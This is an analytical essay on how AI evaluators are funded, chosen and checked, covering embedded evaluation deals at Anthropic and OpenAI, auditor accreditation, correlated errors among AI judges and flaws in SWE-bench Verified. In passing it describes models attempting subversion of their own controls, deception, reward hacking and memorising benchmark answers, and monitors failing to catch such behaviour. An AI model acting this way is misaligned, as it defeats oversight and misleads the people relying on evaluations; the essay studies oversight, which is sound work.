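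The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and a team at the Ministry of Defence (MOD) carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the one that probably destroyed the aircraft. It nevertheless gave the MOD team and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the job. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed employee to the critical handover meeting, then signed off BAE's work without reading any of its reports, according to Haddon-Cave. The MOD team later classified the fire risk as "tolerable".

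QinetiQ's customer appears to have been the MOD, so BAE had not paid for its approval. Haddon-Cave instead blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, which made the safety case seem like paperwork. He wrote that the MOD team had "outsourced its thinking". Each organisation relied on work that it assumed another had done properly. Paying QinetiQ from a central pool would not have made anyone read the reports, but a second reviewer would probably have exposed the problem by asking QinetiQ a few questions about them.

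The MOD accepted 80 of the inquiry's 84 recommendations. Haddon-Cave particularly welcomed its decision to create an independent authority for the airworthiness of military aircraft. He had also recommended that the MOD prepare its own safety cases, because he thought it needed to understand the risks and not just buy somebody else's assurance.

### Who else could pay?

A government could pay AI evaluators out of taxes, so that no developer could punish a harsh report by withholding a fee. But a minister who wants the national AI industry to grow may not welcome bad news about its leading company. The Nimrod's operator was a public body, and its support organisation had been ordered to cut costs by 20% in five years. Haddon-Cave concluded that such pressure had distracted the MOD from safety.

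A government could charge developers a compulsory levy and choose the evaluators itself. The companies that create the risk would then fund the evaluations, and none could withhold payment over a result it disliked. But a levy needs legislation, and developers could lobby to keep the rate low or restrict what the money pays for.

Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund that companies could set up without a new law. Leading developers would each contribute perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million, and an independent nonprofit would run the fund. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators, and rotate them after a set period. This would prevent a developer from rewarding its own evaluator for leniency. But developers as a group might still prefer a lenient fund, and could threaten to leave a strict one. Gujarat's central pool did not have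 this weakness, because the researchers raised the money and the factories had no control over it.

Insurers have a better reason to want accurate inspections, because they lose money if they insure something dangerous too cheaply. After a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into the TÜV organisations, which now also inspect cars, medical devices and other products.

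AI catastrophes would be much harder to insure than boiler explosions. Insurers have few past claims for calculating premiums, and one failure could affect customers around the world at once. An insurer also has little reason to care about damage beyond its policy limit or the point of bankruptcy, so it might tolerate a small chance of an enormous disaster. Koivula and Tlaie recognise that AI's risks are unusually widespread and want stronger liability laws to make insurance work. Brundage and colleagues mention requests to governments about excluding AI risks from policies, which suggests that some insurers would rather avoid the business.

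Customers could pay the evaluators instead, as investors once paid S&P. But each customer would be tempted to let others buy the evaluation and then use the result for free. People who might be harmed by a model without ever using it would have no say in what the evaluators looked for.

### Work for governments and work for private firms

A government that pays for audits must still decide whether to carry them out itself. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing systems, mostly American, which covered such things as aircraft, medical software, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. They describe four kinds of auditor in simplified form:

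| Auditor | Main incentive | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Government body | Public scrutiny | Slow to expand, but can build expertise if the public cares enough |
| Private firm that a government appoints | Good work wins the next appointment | Specialist staff, but slow tendering |
| Private firm that the company chooses | Leniency wins the next appointment | Specialist staff, quick to expand |
| The company's own staff | The company's interests | Available at once and familiar with the product |

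Governments tended to do more of the auditing themselves when the risks were uncertain and could harm outsiders, when checking was costly, and when auditors needed to see sensitive information. They also did more of it in industries with only a few large companies. In nuclear cybersecurity, which has most of these features, public bodies judge the evidence but share the work of collecting it with plant staff.

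Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should be directly involved in safety-critical tests of advanced AI models, especially tests that require access to a model's internals. They think private firms under public oversight may be more efficient at auditing a developer's management and security, and at tests that only involve prompting the model. A large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of public employees for this work.

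This division is sensible, but the evidence for it is limited. Stein and colleagues assumed that a system works well when the type of auditor suits the industry, and did not measure how well any of the nine systems worked. Their comparison therefore mainly shows how governments have divided the work so far. A government may have taken over the riskiest audits because it does them better, or because voters demanded it after an accident.

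### What does not carry over to AI

The Gujarat experiment relied on cheap checks of auditors' readings, in which a technician could return to the same chimney about ten days later and take another reading. Nobody can use a second measurement to check a judgement that a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe this year.

Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens would hardly help in judging an evaluator's accuracy, since even a dangerous model can go years without causing one. Paying evaluators for accuracy could even do harm, because an evaluator who always reported no risk would look accurate in almost every year until the catastrophe.

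Random assignment would also be harder. The Gujarat experiment had between 34 and 42 audit firms, all doing much the same work, whereas only a few organisations can test a frontier model thoroughly. An evaluator may need months to learn a developer's systems, and would lose much of that knowledge if it moved to another company every year. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need this kind of initial learning. A central fund would not remove every tie to the developer either, since an evaluator that takes no fees may still depend on the company for access to its models.

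A funder could still have a second team check some of an AI evaluator's work, as the engineering colleges checked readings, by rerunning a random sample of the tests or rereading a sample of the model's transcripts. This would catch evaluators who skipped the work or misreported the results, as many auditors did in Gujarat, but a second team using the same methods could easily miss a danger that the first team missed.

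Duflo and colleagues also mention a theoretical proposal to catch careless monitors by secretly changing what they are supposed to observe and checking whether they report the change. For AI, someone could train a particular dangerous behaviour into a model, give the model to an evaluator among ordinary ones, and record whether the evaluator finds the behaviour. Repeating this enough times would give an estimate of how often the evaluator passes a dangerous model. The estimate would apply only to dangers that people know how to plant, and a danger that arises by accident in training may be harder to find.

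## How are AI evaluators chosen, paid and checked today?

In the Gujarat experiment, a factory had to accept an auditor it had neither chosen nor paid. By contrast, for the agreements that AI developers announced in the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each chose the organisations that would examine them and settled terms with each one separately. One organisation now has embedded evaluators at Anthropic, who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. Others got access to a handful of models for a few weeks.

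### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic is sorting its evaluators into three tiers, according to a Reuters report that Channel NewsAsia carried in October:

1. Evaluators in the first tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
2. Those in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic may still require redactions, which they can challenge in public.
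3. Those in the third tier have access close to an employee's, with similar rights to publish.

METR is the only organisation in the third tier. Six of its staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. According to Infobae, Anthropic's employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Excluding architecture could matter for safety, because a change in a model's design can make its reasoning harder to monitor.

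Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can insist on redactions in narrow categories set in advance. METR may then say whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. METR (2026) has already assessed Anthropic's redactions in its review of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, for which it saw the unredacted original and applied four criteria. This gives readers a judgment from someone who has seen the missing passages, but it helps only if METR is willing to criticize a company it wants to keep working with.

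METR won these terms after hard bargaining. Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed. Anthropic replied that the sources' description did not fit all its discussions, and that the evaluators it already knew had control of their own methods and conclusions. Anthropic reserves the right to approve reports by firms new to it while the two sides get used to working together.

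Both companies worry that an evaluator could carry secrets to a rival. They discussed having their own employees watch embedded teams, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Anthropic's agreement separates the six METR staff from the rest of METR. This protects Anthropic's secrets but weakens one of the best reasons for using outsiders, which is that they can recognise a problem they have seen at another company.

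Infobae also lists four conditions that Anthropic thinks an outside evaluator should meet: expertise, economic and operational independence from the company, sufficient access, and freedom to publish without prior restriction. Two of Anthropic's arrangements don't meet all four. SecureBio, which is reviewing one chapter of the August risk report, is in the first tier and can't publish without approval. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after that review.

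The other is with Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic named in September as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays for this work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025. A harsh report could therefore lose Faculty a client and damage Accenture's business. Faculty may still do excellent work, but it isn't economically independent.

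The size of METR's team has also drawn criticism. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He pointed out that large banks, to which Anthropic had compared itself, have teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack supports his point, since its investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents for a single incident.

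### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. On 16 November 2026 it announced that four organisations would work more closely with the company, each on a different problem:

- Apollo Research will test four of OpenAI's claims about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the controls on itself or its successors. The claims are that training didn't encourage subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.
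- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. The two have also agreed in outline on an assessment of the monitors.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended.
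- Goodfire, which develops tools for studying the internals of models, will analyse models during training and help OpenAI to debug them.

The table compares these arrangements with Anthropic's. The developer chose the organisation in every row.

| Evaluator | Access | Publication | Money and other ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with access like that of the company's risk staff | No veto; redaction in set categories, which METR may dispute in public | Takes no fee; gets free use of models |
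| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval | Reviewed the previous report in a pilot |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Under discussion in October | Under discussion in October | Anthropic pays, and has a joint business group with the parent company |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models, data and staff | Two reports, after redaction | Earlier joint research with OpenAI |
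| METR at OpenAI | One large training run | Findings, after redaction | Takes no fee; gets free use of models |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; a handful of models and selected tests | Its own report, after redaction; nothing on internal-only models | Takes no fee; OpenAI supplies computing, equipment and workspace |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internals during training | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | OpenAI reportedly considered buying it |

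METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* discloses that METR uses free tokens (units of model use) from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. A company that stopped providing them would slow down much of METR's work. METR also evaluated two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, without the developer's involvement. DeepSeek had published the weights, so it could not punish an unwelcome finding by withdrawing the models, as a developer can when an evaluator tests an unreleased model.

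Zvi relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks the new arrangement looks much like contract work. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence, but the possibility of another offer gives it a strong reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. Goodfire can help OpenAI's researchers find faults, but outsiders should give less weight to its assurance that the faults are gone.

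### What OpenAI's assessors can publish

Apollo can't publish a claim based only on a conversation with an OpenAI employee. OpenAI must formally attest to the claim, or Apollo must verify it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week during training, Apollo can report this if it can confirm it from the monitor's logs. If there are no logs and OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

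The rule has a sensible purpose, because the engineer may be wrong and a formal statement commits the company to an answer. But it gives OpenAI control over evidence that may be impossible to get elsewhere. Often only people can say what managers knew about a model's behavior or why they went ahead, since logs just record what the model did. A reader who learns that OpenAI declined to attest to something also can't tell whether the matter was trivial.

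OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not do so simply because a finding is unfavourable. A breach of this promise would be hard to show, because a damaging finding about an unreleased model nearly always depends on confidential information. Apollo's main protection is the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency".

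Transluce has editorial control of its report, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction, because most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of an internal research model. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed dangerous behaviour in a model like that one, the public would not see the result, although the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete, unredacted findings.

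Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also explains what happens if the two sides disagree. Transluce can ask for more access during the assessment, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce can take a refusal to OpenAI's executives and then to the same committee, and it will report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. The right to report publicly may prove the most useful, because it gives OpenAI a reason to refuse fewer requests.

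### Has OpenAI kept its September promise?

In September, Altman promised that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with that employee.

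An approved list of interviewees can hide a problem even if the company draws it up in good faith. Suppose 20 of a developer's 1,000 researchers know that a monitor has been missing something. If the developer picks 15 people for evaluators to interview without considering the monitor, there is about a 74% chance that none of them knows about the problem. A developer that wanted to hide it could make that 100%. Apollo may suggest people for the list, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, but it can't suggest someone it has no reason to think of.

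Critics also object to how narrow the tasks are. Zvi points out that none of the four organisations is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope is "less expansive". Apollo argued in September that meaningful testing requires employee-level access, but accepted much less in November. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, argues that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI set different terms for each assessor or have the final say on much of what they investigate.

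OpenAI has given several reasons for its terms. It told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and observing cooling-off periods. The company says they balance deep access against security and confidentiality. It also says the assessments support its commitments under the White House accord. Zvi finds that plausible, but notes that OpenAI's announcement didn't mention Altman's much stronger pledge.

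The lack of standards is a weak excuse, since Anthropic had given METR much broader access a month earlier without any. The concern about secrets is more serious. METR staff now examine some of both companies' most sensitive work, and neither company has had time to learn whether the safeguards against leaks are adequate. That could justify starting with a short pilot. It is harder to see how it justifies a list of approved employees, because evaluators who have passed OpenAI's screening and signed its agreements are no more likely to leak what an unapproved employee tells them than what an approved one does.

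The critics are right that OpenAI has given evaluators less access than its chief executive promised, though it has given much more than any law required. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which should make it clearer whether November's terms were a first step. OpenAI has said this assessment will include information on how the results of its evaluations affect decisions to release a model.

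### Three dismissals

At the start of October, six weeks before it announced the pilots, OpenAI dismissed three employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who had worked closely with outside evaluators on the Hugging Face inquiry. OpenAI's first statement accused them of mishandling sensitive information outside company procedures. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reported that the alleged mishandling included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates models.

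Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the inquiry. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said the company told him it had fired him for how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR *was* his job. He believes he was really fired for spending months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. According to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three wrote in an open letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

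OpenAI responded on 9 October with a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said an investigation had uncovered a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns and said it forgives mistakes made in good faith. It declined to say more because it generally keeps employment matters private.

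An outsider can't tell which account is true. OpenAI may have evidence that it would be wrong to publish, and the three have a stake in how people see their dismissal. They may also have broken a rule that the company would have overlooked in employees who caused less trouble.

The dismissals could make evaluators' work harder whichever account is true. An employee who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong can't tell which conversations with METR are safe, so the easiest course is to say little. Wang thinks the lesson for remaining staff is that they could be next if they work closely with outside safety groups. OpenAI could reduce that fear without discussing the case by telling all its staff exactly what they may share with an evaluator. The November agreements offer some guidance, but anyone not on the approved list must, in effect, ask the company first.

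### What evaluators ask for

Evaluators have begun to set conditions of their own. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, publishes AEF-1, a standard for the conditions evaluators work under. SecureBio compared the four days it had with Astra against this standard, and Transluce will do the same for its work at OpenAI. If many evaluators do this, readers will be able to compare their working conditions. But an evaluator can disclose that it fell short of AEF-1 and go ahead anyway, so the standard helps readers judge how far to trust an evaluation but does little to improve the evaluation itself.

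More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter from evaluators in September 2026. The letter calls for evaluators to have independent control of their findings, broad access to developers and protection from retaliation. It also argues that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, which would rule out Faculty at Anthropic. In October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and disclose any redactions and limits on access.

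Evaluators have little power to insist on any of this. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", even if nobody tells them so. An organisation that refuses poor terms may lose its place to one that accepts them. A joint refusal would be much more effective, and the letter could be a first step towards one.

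These demands would protect evaluators from developers but would do little to protect the public from a careless evaluator. An organisation could have full access, no financial ties and complete freedom to publish, yet still be bad at finding dangerous behaviour.

### Who checks the evaluators?

Mostly nobody checks AI evaluators today. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* describes a field without shared rules on independence, agreed methods or a reliable way to recognise a competent firm. A large company that needs an evaluator calls one of a few well-known names. Shea Brown, who runs the audit firm BABL AI, told Fathom that clients can't tell from outside who is able to do the work, and that he would set up accreditation first. Accreditation is formal confirmation by a higher body that an auditor or laboratory is competent and impartial. Fathom and the firms it interviewed would benefit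 from a larger and better organised market, but the problem they describe is real.

One kind of AI auditor can already obtain accreditation. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. A national accreditation body checks that each firm has competent auditors and manages its conflicts of interest, and can withdraw accreditation if it doesn't. This is the best-developed system for checking AI auditors, but it covers the ones who reveal least about a model, because they examine a company's management procedures. The standard includes no test of how well organisations like METR or Apollo discover what a model can do.

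Laws and bills divide up the power to choose and remove an auditor in different ways. For comparison, the last row shows how the United States checks the auditors of company accounts:

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor or evaluator | Who can check or remove it |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The company | A national accreditation body |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer, from those who meet the Code's criteria | The AI Office can question the choice |
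| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The European Commission | The Commission |
| California's SB 813 (2025 version) | The developer, from bodies that the state approves | The state's attorney general |
| California's AB 1405 (2025 version) | The company, from auditors enrolled with the state | A state agency keeps the register and takes complaints |
| US company accounts | The company's audit committee | A public oversight board |

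Under the EU's Code of Practice, outside evaluators must understand the danger in question, have experience of testing models, keep information secure and agree to protect trade secrets. A developer that searches early and finds nobody qualified can proceed without one, but must account for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. This exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers a reason to reject candidates. Under the AI Act itself, if a developer hasn't supplied enough information, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can fine a developer that refuses access. Of the arrangements in the table, this is the closest to the Gujarat experiment, because the developer doesn't choose the expert.

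The 2025 version of SB 813, a California bill that Fathom campaigned for, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers. A certified developer would have gained some protection in lawsuits brought by people its model had harmed. The attorney general could have withdrawn approval from lax bodies, but because developers would have chosen among the approved ones, the bodies could have competed for business by being lenient unless the attorney general was vigilant. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let people report misconduct. Enrolment makes a bad auditor easier to trace, but it does not prove that an auditor is competent.

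Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. If auditor accreditation isn't ready by then, developers could meet a legal duty with audits from firms whose competence nobody has tested.

Some people have proposed an "auditor of auditors" for AI. American accounting has had one, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, since Enron's collapse. The board inspects audit firms' work and can fine firms or bar them from auditing listed companies. Compulsory fees fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, appoints and can remove its members.

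A board like this would give AI evaluators more to lose. An accounting firm that signs a false report risks its right to practise, whereas an AI evaluator has no licence and risks mainly its reputation. Fathom points out that it is unclear whether an evaluator would be liable if a model it had passed later caused harm. The main difficulty would be finding inspectors, who would need to understand model testing at least as well as the people they inspect. Most people with that knowledge already work for an evaluator or a developer.

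The American and British governments also have their own institutes for evaluating AI. Public money pays for the institutes' work, but their access to unreleased models has depended largely on goodwill. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes OpenAI's agreements with both institutes as voluntary. Another government can also limit that access. The US government blocked the British institute's early access to models, a restriction that it reportedly lifted in October 2026.

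## How can many evaluators agree and all be wrong?

Since almost nobody checks AI evaluators, a regulator might ask several to examine the same model and go with the majority. The best-known argument for this is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785. It applies when each member of a group has the same better-than-even chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and when their errors are independent, so that one member's mistake makes another's no more likely. Under these conditions, the majority is right more often than any single member, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

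For example, suppose five evaluators are each right 80% of the time. The chance that at least three of them are right is

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 94%

Suppose that half the time all five repeat one shared verdict, perhaps because they all ran the same test, and that this verdict is also right 80% of the time. The majority is then right 87% of the time, halfway between 94% and 80%. A majority of three evaluators who worked independently would be right more often, about 90% of the time.

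Sharing verdicts reduces the reliability of unanimous verdicts even more. Five evaluators who work separately are all wrong about once in 3,000 cases, but if all five give one shared verdict in half of cases, they are all wrong about once in ten. A unanimous verdict is then right 85% of the time, while the majority of a divided panel is right 91% of the time, because disagreement shows that the evaluators reached their own conclusions. Real evaluators seldom share verdicts so completely, so a dissent is rarely this reassuring. But a regulator who sees five identical verdicts should ask how the evaluators came to agree before treating the verdicts as five independent judgments.

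### How many opinions is a panel worth?

Statisticians measure this with a correlation r between the evaluators' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the evaluators always err together. If every pair among n evaluators has the same correlation, the effective number of opinions is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

When people make independent errors, the errors partly cancel out, and the average of n opinions has only 1/n of the variance of one opinion. Correlated errors cancel less, so the average varies as much as it would with a smaller number of independent opinions, which is the number the formula gives.

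In the example with shared verdicts, r is 0.5, so the five evaluators are equivalent to about 1.7 independent opinions. A hundred of them would be equivalent to just under two, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which is 2 here. A regulator would improve the panel's reliability much more by adding one evaluator with different methods than by adding dozens with the same ones.

The jury theorem also works in reverse if the members are usually wrong. Suppose each of five independent evaluators catches only 30% of models with a certain hidden danger. A majority vote would catch just 16% of them. Holding back any model that at least one evaluator fails would catch 83%. But if each evaluator wrongly fails 5% of safe models, that rule would also hold back 23% of the safe ones.

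### What AI evaluators have in common

The same few organisations examine most frontier models. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a blind spot in its methods could affect judgements of both companies. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that tracks AI progress, republishes METR's time horizons on its own page, *METR Time Horizons*. The page states that the figures come directly from METR, but a reader who saw the same number in both places could easily mistake the repetition for independent confirmation.

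Evaluators may also share funders and suppliers. OpenAI has supplied METR with free models and Transluce with computing, and it paid for the development of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that Epoch AI runs. A funder can cause a shared error without interfering with anyone's results. If it pays for work on only some dangers, no one it funds will find the others.

Developers, governments and newspapers that use the same benchmark all inherit its mistakes. Different benchmarks can also share a flaw. *Against the METR graph*, published by Transformer, argues that METR's well-known chart of time horizons relies on unrealistic tasks and a small, biased sample of people. Defenders point out that other benchmarks show similar trends. A reply published by Transformer objects that many of those benchmarks also use artificial tasks, and that their figures for how long the tasks take humans are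 often guesses. If so, their agreement with METR is weaker evidence than it seems, though it could still rule out errors peculiar to METR's own tasks.

### AI models as judges

Evaluators increasingly use AI models to mark answers and read transcripts, because people can't keep up with the volume. They sometimes use a panel of models from different companies to guard against one model's quirks. This works well only if the models make different mistakes.

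*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven companies. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators. The correlation between the models' errors averaged 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes.

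The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, which would almost never happen with independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy, even when they could use the correct answers.

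Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. Judges might also err together just because some pairs are hard for everyone, but Kohli found that differences in difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the shortfall.

Other studies have found similar results on quite different tasks:

- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on published leaderboards. On some benchmarks, according to Kohli's summary, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time.
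- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) looked at forecasts by three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, against 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. By the formula, the three models were worth about 1.2 opinions, whereas three people with a correlation of 0.2 would be worth 2.1.
- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave legal questions to 15 models. A majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. At least one model knew the answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often buried it, because the models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

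Choosing models from different companies only partly solves the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* describes a Google model and one from the company Writer that gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them. The study also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Combining better AI judges may therefore help less, even though each is more reliable alone.

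None of these studies asked models to judge whether another model was dangerous, so the correlation could be higher or lower on that task. A second AI reader is still unlikely to catch what the first one missed. When METR's investigators had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack, the investigators' own spot checks were probably more useful than a second reading by the same model.

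### Following earlier verdicts

Evaluators with different methods and independent opinions can still make the same mistake if they see one another's verdicts. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed how in a 1992 paper on what they called informational cascades. In their model, people decide one after another. Each has a private judgement and can see what earlier people decided, but not why.

Suppose each private judgement about a model is right 70% of the time. The first evaluator announces her own. If the second one's judgement agrees with hers, he says the same. If it conflicts, the evidence is evenly balanced, so he tosses a coin. There are three possible results:

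| First two verdicts | Probability | What the third evaluator does |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × ½) = 59.5% | Follows them, whatever her own judgement |
| Both wrong | 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × ½) = 19.5% | Follows them, whatever her own judgement |
| One of each | 21% | Starts afresh, as the first evaluator did |

If the first two verdicts match, the third evaluator does best to follow them, because together they outweigh her own judgement. Her verdict then adds no information, so the fourth evaluator is in the same position, as is everyone after him. If the first two verdicts differ, they cancel out and the process begins again with the next pair. Each pair has a 19.5% chance of both being wrong and a 59.5% chance of both being right, so the group eventually settles on the wrong answer with probability 19.5/(19.5 + 59.5), or about 25%.

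That is barely better than the 30% error rate of one person working alone, no matter how long the queue is. If a hundred people had voted without seeing one another's verdicts, the majority would have been wrong less than 0.01% of the time. Everyone in the queue does the best they can with what they know, but later people reveal only whom they followed, so the group never learns what evidence they had.

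If people trusted their own judgement whenever the evidence was balanced, the group would settle on the wrong answer only about 16% of the time. It would help more if evaluators published their evidence along with their verdicts, or wrote down their conclusions before reading anybody else's, much as Lewis advises experts to do. Even a cascade that a thousand people are following depends on the judgements of the first few, so one good piece of public evidence can overturn it.

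Benchmark adoption can work much the same way. A developer reports a score because its rivals do, and an analyst trusts the benchmark because every developer reports it. Few of them will have read the test questions.

### A benchmark that engineers had checked

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of how well AI models write software. It came from a larger 2023 benchmark, SWE-bench, which uses real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a bug report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and has to write a fix. Its code must then pass every one of a set of hidden tests. Some of these fail on the original code and should pass once the bug is fixed, while the others check that the fix hasn't broken anything else.

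OpenAI found that some of these tasks were unfair, for example because the report was too vague or the tests rejected correct fixes. It hired experienced software engineers to review 1,699 of them, with three engineers reviewing each task independently. In August 2024 it released the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. Developers across the industry reported their scores on it when they launched new models.

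By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the test had reached a limit, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and a second team rechecked any flaw they reported. The audit found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of these tasks, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

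The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that accepted only one way of writing the fix. In one task, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the bug report, so a model that fixed the bug with a function of any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things nobody had asked for. One report described a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests also covered two other bugs that the original programmer had fixed at the same time.

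The 59.4% applies only to the tasks that o3 found hard, not to all 500. But the roughly 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the full benchmark. If nobody could solve them without inside knowledge, the highest honest score was about 84%, and the best models had almost reached it.

Some models had seen some of the answers in training, because the bug reports and fixes were public and developers train models on public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or descriptions word for word. Separately, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, it recalled the later release notes, which named an option that the tests required. A higher score could therefore mean that a model had memorised more of the answers. OpenAI stopped reporting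 scores on the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended the newer SWE-bench Pro.

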